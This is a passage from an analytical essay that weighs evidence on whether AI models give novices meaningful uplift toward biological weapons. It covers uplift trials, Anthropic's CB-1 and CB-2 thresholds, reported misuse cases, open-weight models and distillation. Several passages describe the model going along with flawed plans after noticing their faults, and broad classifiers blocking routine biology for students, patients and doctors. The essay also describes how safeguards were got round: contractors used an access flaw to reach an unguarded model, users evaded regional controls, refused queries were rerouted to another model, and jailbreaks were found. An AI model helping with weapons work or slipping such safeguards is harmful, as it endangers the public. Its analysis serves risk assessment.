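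The ratio is also imprecise because the groups were so small. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose that each group had ten people, that the averages were 30% and 76%, and that individual scores were typically about 20 points from their group's average. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 3.9. Chance would be unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the second decimal place of the ratio would mean little.

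The figure of 2.53 is a ratio of marks, and the more common mistake is to read it as a multiple of the chance of success. In a plan with five essential steps worth 20% each, someone who gets two right scores 40% and fails. Someone who gets four right scores 80%, twice as much, and also fails. A third person who gets all five right scores 100%, only a quarter more than the second, but has a plan that might work. So a smaller improvement in marks may add much more danger than a doubling. Anthropic's count of critical failures is a more useful measure of the danger. People with Opus 4 made substantially fewer of them than the internet-only group, but they still made some.

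The trial also tested only one part of the process of obtaining a weapon, and only on paper. Anthropic called such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. It still thought they made it plausible that a model could help a non-expert more than the internet can. It presented them as an update to RAND's exercise with 2023 models, which had found no significant difference.

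Amodei went further in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to a large benefit from models in several of the areas that matter, and that people using them might be two or three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence for this. If he was referring to the planning trial, he treated a ratio of scores as a ratio of probabilities of success, which the trial can't support. Active Site's laboratory trial in summer 2025 found no clear increase in success on its main tasks, though it was too small to rule out a doubling.

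The essay is also where he came closest to saying that the forecast had come true. Halfway through the forecast window, he thought that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of producing a weapon. He didn't say how close they were to that point.

### OpenAI reaches the same position

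OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its assistant that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this, and described the classification as a precaution.

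A competitor with its own models and framework reached the same view within two months, which lends that view some support. But the agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because both companies use SecureBio's virology test, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and had decided to act before they had proof. They mainly share the judgment that the earlier reassurance no longer held.

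### Two thresholds for 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a system card with each major model, which describes the tests and the decision to release the model. It also publishes a periodic Risk Report covering all of its models and safeguards. Anthropic issued the first Risk Report the same month, with separate chapters on known and novel weapons.

The company uses a different threshold for each:

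- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and to use it.
- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

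The forecast was that more people would become able to attack, which is much closer to CB-1 than to CB-2. A model could do everything Amodei described to the Senate without coming near CB-2. Most of the argument in 2026 has still been about CB-2, because Anthropic had by then stopped contesting CB-1.

| Model | Date | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (novel weapons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Probably crossed | Not crossed |
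| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but a much less clear judgment than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, with the same extra safeguards as Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Biology safeguards kept on the public version | Not crossed |

Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic judged under the new policy. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documents, the model could save even experts substantial time, but with its safeguards in place, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low, though not negligible. *Section 2* of the same summary reports that two experts tested the model's knowledge of chemical weapons and thought it was a useful force multiplier but had no novel insights.

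### Mythos 5

The most detailed assessment from the forecast window is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June. The two models have the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version, with extra safeguards for biology and hacking. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for the few trusted partners who use Mythos 5.

Anthropic treated the model as having crossed CB-1. It decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It expected the model to speed up expert teams working on a novel weapon and to materially improve their chances of success.

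Its strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all three teams that had one on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI, about 36 times as long.

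Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but six teams are too few to establish that. If all six had been equally good, non-specialists would have taken the first two places one time in five by luck. Every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The 72.5 days are the graders' guess.

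Another exercise, in which five teams of three worked on scenarios for a catastrophic attack, had less impressive results. Each team had a biologist, an expert in operations and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, and the least at acquiring and producing an agent. Those are the stages where the skeptics of 2023 had expected beginners to fail, and these participants included people with doctorates. Experts who tested the plans found critical gaps in all of them.

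Anthropic gave two main reasons for keeping the model below CB-2. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced a new idea that reviewers thought worthwhile, and its judgment was poor. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and went ahead with the plan anyway, or gave an optimistic timetable and withdrew it as soon as someone objected. Anthropic also noted that it hadn't tested any of the model's designs in a laboratory.

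These weaknesses also matter for CB-1, because a novice is less likely than an expert to override a model that goes along with a bad plan. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work out of the model required substantial expertise in both science and language models. If that is still true, experts, who need these models least, may gain the most from them, which isn't the danger Amodei described in 2023. However, non-experts in the chemical trial also did significantly better with the model than with the internet alone, although the internet-only group had just three people.

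### The change to the novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 two weeks before it published this system card. Under the earlier version, a model had to be able to "significantly help" people such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Since version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, a model has to "functionally substitute" for world-leading experts.

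For example, suppose an expert team has a 5% chance of developing a novel weapon, and a model raises this to 15% by making everyone faster. The model has significantly helped the team but hasn't replaced anybody, so it would probably cross the old threshold and stay below the new one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the August Risk Report's implication that a model may give significant uplift and still miss the new threshold.

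Mythos 5 looks like such a case. Anthropic says the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, a description that is hard to distinguish from the old test.

Anthropic says it changed the wording to more closely match the danger it is worried about. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that follows changes to companies' terms, Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. The new definition has some merit. Almost any good research tool "significantly helps" a team of biologists, so the old wording might eventually have covered models that added little danger. Asking whether the team would still need to recruit a particular kind of specialist gives testers something more definite to look for.

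The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, accepts that substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also objects to revising thresholds as models approach them. The original idea was that a company would commit in advance to a specific action if a specific event occurred. He thinks companies should sometimes honour a threshold even when they no longer believe it's in the right place, and that the bar for changing one because of a pending event should be much higher.

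This seems right about the commitment, though the change affected the release less than one might expect. Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and began a programme to let vetted scientists apply for fuller access. It was acting as if Mythos 5 had crossed a threshold that it officially had not crossed. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes making this practice explicit, with intermediate levels that depend on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. At present, an outsider can't tell from the policy what Anthropic will do about a model that is close to CB-2.

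The rewording doesn't affect the forecast directly. CB-1, the threshold about people with basic training, still turns on whether a model can "significantly help".

### The end of the window and after

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of 14 August is the closest to an official assessment at the end of the forecast window, because it covers the company's models as of 15 July, ten days short of three years after the testimony. According to a security blogger's review, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had also found a long gap in its classifiers' coverage, which affected its view of known weapons.

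Anthropic's "low" rating described the risk that remained after accounting for its safeguards and its view of who was likely to attack. Amodei's forecast was about models without safeguards, so the rating is not direct evidence against it. A company could truthfully report a low risk from a model that would be very dangerous if someone stole it. In June, Anthropic thought that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's abilities without the safeguards.

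The later system cards report modest progress. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams and got a less dramatic but probably more believable result than June's. This time the two specialist teams did slightly better overall, though the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the non-specialists', and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

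Anthropic also asked some of its staff fellows with scientific training to try designing an agent capable of mass harm. They had not helped with red teaming before. Their plans were only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory procedures. The fellows found they had to draw on their own knowledge to ask questions that would get useful answers.

The most relevant observation for novices is that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them forward. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten and figures that were guesses. The model had almost stopped inventing citations, but it sometimes misreported the findings of real papers, which is harder for a beginner to notice than a paper that doesn't exist. The problem was similar in 2023, when errors were more common and Casagrande's virologists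 could pick out Claude's good answers but a novice couldn't.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps strong biology safeguards on the public version and invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for the other version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's main biological results. In two new exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither estimate can be compared with June's 72.5, because the tasks were different.

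### How much weight the judgments can bear

Some of these findings are based on ratings from very few people. Three chemists rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Two gave it 3 and the third gave it 0. The average was 2, which none of them chose, and it would have been 3 if the third chemist had agreed with the others. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. With panels this small, a one-point change between models may only reflect which experts were available.

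The experts were also rating scenarios they had helped produce, and people tend to judge their own plans generously. In June they judged theirs largely feasible, whereas outside reviewers found critical gaps in every plan from the five-team trial. The two exercises differed in other ways, so this tendency may not fully explain the different results.

Automated tests avoid this problem but have others. On SecureBio's virology test, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 all scored between 56% and 59%, against 22% for experts, so the test no longer distinguishes between new models. On two longer tasks, Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of them, slightly below the weaker Mythos Preview, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that left out steps the graders rewarded. That may well be true, but if a model can score below 0.80 because its answers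 are short, it is unclear what the threshold is for.

Ho and Berg had made a broader version of this complaint in June 2025. They thought outsiders could clearly interpret the published results only of standard question-and-answer tests, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, because developers hadn't disclosed enough about the other evaluations to show what a given performance meant. Mowshowitz raised a similar problem with the 5.2 card when he asked what higher number would have triggered CB-2. He agrees with most of these decisions, including that this model doesn't cross the threshold, but he isn't convinced that the method will give warning before a model crosses it.

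Anthropic is also assessing its own work, with help from outside firms including Deloitte, SecureBio and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that scored the models' biological designs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, may request an outside review of a Risk Report, but according to Mowshowitz it hadn't requested one for the August report.

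It is hard to say which way self-interest would bias the results. A finding of danger makes a model sound powerful and supports the warning that Anthropic's chief executive gave in 2023. But it also obliges the company to pay for classifiers, turn away some legitimate scientists and guard its weights more closely. For CB-1, Anthropic accepted those burdens without proof that it had to, which is some evidence of good faith. Its handling of CB-2 is harder to see as good faith, because it reworded the threshold just before it would have had to decide whether Mythos 5 had crossed the old one.

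The most common misreading of these assessments is to take "we cannot rule it out" to mean "we have shown it". Suppose a company must be 95% sure that a model is harmless before releasing it without special safeguards. It will apply the safeguards to a model with a 6% chance of being dangerous and to one with a 90% chance, and its announcement will read the same in both cases. This is a sensible rule for deciding on safeguards, but it makes the announcement a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. ASL-3 is a precaution of this kind, so people are wrong to cite it as proof that AI can now help novices build weapons.

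Anthropic's policy allows it to spend less effort on testing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place, because the answer no longer changes what it does. In June it wrote that it would class a model like Mythos 5 as CB-1 unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It therefore has little reason to measure how much its newest models help a person with basic training, which is the part of the 2023 forecast that most needs checking.

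## Has anyone misused models this way, and have safeguards held?

As of early December 2026, no mass-casualty biological attack is publicly known to have involved help from AI. The fullest record of worrying use is the biology section of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously published such evidence about its own service.

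### The five cases

The people involved were working scientists, and they or their suppliers bypassed the controls that block access to Claude in certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Research | Claude models | What Claude did | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military institute | Not specified | Edited later write-ups of the research | Blocked the original grant application |
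| Adapting an animal virus with pandemic potential to mammals | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing | Kept the work off stronger models |
| Studying how a family of viruses evades immunity | Opus 5 | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Let it through |
| Cataloguing and optimising venom molecules, with new painkillers as a stated aim | Not specified | Helped build the catalogue and the design software | Largely let it through |
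| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Not specified | Helped with the projects and co-wrote progress reports | Largely let it through |

The amount of help varied a lot. The scientist adapting an animal virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical, and much less than a stronger model would have given. Opus 5 did more for the scientist studying immune evasion, supplying the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. That surely saved time, but Anthropic didn't report whether the application was any good.

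None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, so they don't show what the best models of 2026 would do for similar users. They also reveal little about novices. These scientists already had training and colleagues, and the one working on the animal virus probably had samples of it too. Amodei's forecast was about people with none of these. The cases are closer to the danger behind CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which is that a model might strengthen an already capable team.

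The five cases don't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found between December 2025 and August 2026. It also checked 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic said some of the others had notable potential for misuse but, as Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report*, didn't say how many.

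### Weapons work or ordinary science?

Anthropic couldn't tell what the research was for because the same experiment can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. A careful weapons developer would phrase every request as normal science, so open talk of mass murder more often comes from amateurs. The user may not know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive.

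The company therefore relied on context. It was suspicious of the mosquito-borne virus project because the work aimed to make the virus more harmful and was to take place at a military institute. In the toxin project, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in the progress reports vague. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, conceded that the company doesn't know whether the virus research "was meant to be weaponised".

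Two former officials who read Anthropic's account before publication were more alarmed. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's biological defence under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the account as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

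Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. All the pathogens cause disease somewhere in the world, so there are good reasons to study them, and the American military also pays for research on infections that threaten its troops. Koblentz thought the efforts to evade Anthropic's controls might indicate secrecy, but might equally come from scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. To tell which, he would look at the researchers' publications, their institution, its funding, and other evidence that the country has a weapons programme. Another expert, who asked not to be named, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European counterparts.

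Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber's description assumes something Anthropic said it couldn't establish. Weber may be right about some of the cases, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic withheld the details Koblentz would want.

The timing also invites some scepticism. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic published the cases while preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety. But the company was fairly restrained in its claims, writing that the cases were evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of states' interest in using its models for dual-use research.

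### Plots and prosecutions

The clearest case of a chatbot's involvement in a terrorist attack concerns explosives. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports findings from Tech Against Terrorism that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) also notes that terrorist groups already use AI.

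Two American cases from the autumn of 2026 are slightly closer to biology. Phillips (2026), in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, reported that a federal grand jury had indicted a man for possessing ricin, a toxin that can't spread from one victim to the next as a virus can. Neither of the two charges concerns AI. In November, a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). His civil suit concerns one intended victim. No prosecution seems to have documented AI help with a biological agent.

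In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology published a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy percent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The experts saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less skilled groups and states, as Amodei had told the Senate. But the 70% combines people who think AI already increases the risk with people who expect it to by 2028 or 2029, which is later than Amodei forecast.

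### The classifiers and what they cost

Since Amodei's forecast applied only if safeguards were missing, the quality of the safeguards matters. Anthropic has run classifiers against dangerous biology since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It aimed them narrowly at help that would let a novice make a known weapon with catastrophic potential. They largely let the venom and toxin projects through because both dealt with new compounds and the people doing the work weren't novices.

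By June 2026 Anthropic no longer thought that narrow classifiers were enough for its best model, so it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a question, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Anthropic preferred a crude block to delaying the model for weeks or months while it built a better block.

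Besides virologists, the block affected students, patients trying to understand symptoms or laboratory results, and doctors who wanted help with clinical work.

Some wrongful blocking is hard to avoid, even with an excellent classifier, because dangerous questions are so rare. As an invented example, suppose that one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks only 1% of the harmless ones. It would still block about 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one it stopped.

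On 7 August Anthropic relaxed the block. It had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the system diverted biology questions about 85% less often. Most of the reduction was in questions about everyday health, teaching and clinical work. Fable 5 still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals in the field looser safeguards on some models.

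Questions diverted from Fable 5 go to Opus 5, which drafted the virus researcher's grant application in an hour. Opus 5 has its own classifiers for known weapons, but a scientist whose question Fable 5 won't answer may still get substantial help from it.

Critics think the safeguards are too burdensome. The blogger cremieux argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that an essay describing an imaginary catastrophe doesn't justify restrictions, and that policy should follow data and careful study. This demand is fair but hard to meet, because an attack that a classifier prevents leaves no data. Anthropic could still publish more about what its classifiers stop. If staff reviewed a random sample of blocked conversations and reported how many looked dangerous, readers could judge much better whether the protection justifies the inconvenience.

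### Where the safeguards failed

According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers had not run on its platforms for contractors, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A later search by one of its models flagged 1,197 transcripts. Nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red teaming, and staff who read the other 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

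A few contractors also exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outsider's tip. The company now thinks it more likely that other gaps exist that it doesn't know about, which seems right. The review is reassuring about what these contractors did, but Anthropic admits that someone who wanted to make a weapon could have found a job with one of the vendors.

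Skilled people can also defeat a classifier that is working. Mowshowitz observes that the British government's AI Security Institute seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods, and doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible. Anthropic can repair the weaknesses that friendly testers report, but not those that attackers keep secret.

Account bans have worked less well than classifiers. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service that had supplied Claude to the military-linked virologists, but the operator was back within days. The operator also arranged for another company's model to receive the questions that Claude refused. Anthropic hasn't said which model it was or whether it answered, so Claude's refusal may have protected the public or may only have sent the customer elsewhere.

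No American law required Anthropic to build its classifiers or to publish the cases. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited the company with catching the attempts and publishing them. But in a LinkedIn post that Gounder quotes, he wrote that the more serious bad news was the lack of any government policy requiring developers to assess their models for such dangers. Without such a policy, the least careful developer with a capable model partly determines how well the forecast's condition is met.

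### Open-weight and copied models

An open-weight model may have no safeguards left to defeat, so the danger depends on how good the model is at biology. Brent and McKelvey judged that three models from 2024 gave accurate laboratory guidance, and one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, was open-weight. OpenAI retrained a version of the larger of the open-weight models it released in August 2025 to be better at dangerous biology. It concluded that even this version fell short of its High level, which it had applied to ChatGPT Agent in July.

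Cremieux, who opposes restrictions on American models, estimates in passing that in 2026 the restrictions would delay access to the most advanced abilities by less than a year, because Chinese models would catch up. The estimate isn't based on a test of biological knowledge. If it is roughly right for biology, the best open-weight models in July 2026, when the forecast window ended, were about as good as the leading closed models of July 2025 or a little later.

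That comparison is reassuring in that Active Site gave its beginners models from mid-2025, and they made no clear difference to success on the main laboratory tasks. It is also worrying, because Anthropic first activated ASL-3, as a precaution, for that generation of models. If Anthropic was right to be cautious about Opus 4, the same caution applies to an equally capable model that anyone can download, but there is no way to act on it once the weights are public.

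cremieux treats the short delay as a reason not to bother with restrictions. But a year can be useful if governments spend it on defences that don't depend on the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If they do nothing with the time, his argument is much stronger.

Developers may also be shortening the delay through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic first disclosed unauthorised campaigns to distil Claude in February 2026, and reports that it has since disrupted more, by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and has published the weights of many of them. At its peak, that campaign collected nearly three million exchanges a day.

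The campaign targeted skills such as programming, not biology. But in experiments, Anthropic found that a model distilled from a leading one can help people reach dangerous biological capabilities even if the copied exchanges contain little biology. It thinks this happens because the copy picks up general reasoning ability. The copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping the copying and gave no measurements for biology, so the size of this effect is hard to know.

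Specialised biological tools raise a similar problem. Developers often release them without basic safety assessments, according to researchers whose warning Bettelheim and Owens describe. Some biosecurity specialists used to worry that chatbots would help novices and that specialised tools would help experts do more. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that AI agents that write software are changing these risks, because they could help people alter biological tools or build harmful ones. If so, a tool's built-in safeguards would have to withstand someone with a capable programming assistant.

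### What the absence of attacks shows

It is tempting to conclude from the lack of attacks that the models can't help much. This is weak evidence, mainly because so few people try. Suppose that five people a decade make a serious attempt at a mass-casualty biological attack, and that AI raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 10%. This is a tenfold increase in the danger, yet the chance of a whole decade without a successful attack would still be

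$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

Over a single year, such as the forecast window, the chance of no attack would be about 95% with AI's help and 99.5% without it. A year without an attack would therefore be only slight evidence that AI makes no difference, since it would be about 1.05 times as likely without AI's help as with it.

Anthropic's own estimates for novel weapons lead to the same conclusion. As Mowshowitz reports them, the August Risk Report puts the chance that a given well-resourced actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives one in 500 per actor per decade. Ten such actors would bring the total to one in 50, which Anthropic treats as the high end. Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are much too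 low. But even if the true risk were five times as high, about nine decades in ten would pass without such an attack.

Mowshowitz also thinks it likely that nobody will attack until well after models have made it possible for some people who would, because very few people want to do this, many obstacles remain, and most people never carry out their plans. To make up for the shortage of cases, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, combines past bioterrorism incidents with comparisons from other fields, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. It divides an attack into stages whose probabilities can be estimated separately.

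Safeguards and police work also keep the number of attacks down. If a classifier discourages a would-be attacker, or the police arrest him before he acts, no attack is counted, however much the model could have helped him. The record may also be incomplete, because investigators may not examine a suspect's chatbot history or may not publish what they find, and a small deliberate outbreak can be mistaken for a natural one.

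The absence of known attacks does rule out the most extreme fears. If AI had already given 1,000 people the means to attack, and each had a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, there would be about ten successful attacks a year, too many to go unnoticed. So either far fewer people have gained the ability or those who have it almost never use it.

Hacking is a useful comparison because there are many cases of people misusing models for it. In the same September account, Anthropic describes individuals attacking many victims in campaigns that would have needed a team of skilled operators a year earlier. Amodei feared something very similar in biology. But hackers can make money from an attack, try again within minutes, and work without a laboratory. The contrast could mean that models are less useful in biology, or only that fewer people want their help there and those people face more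 obstacles.
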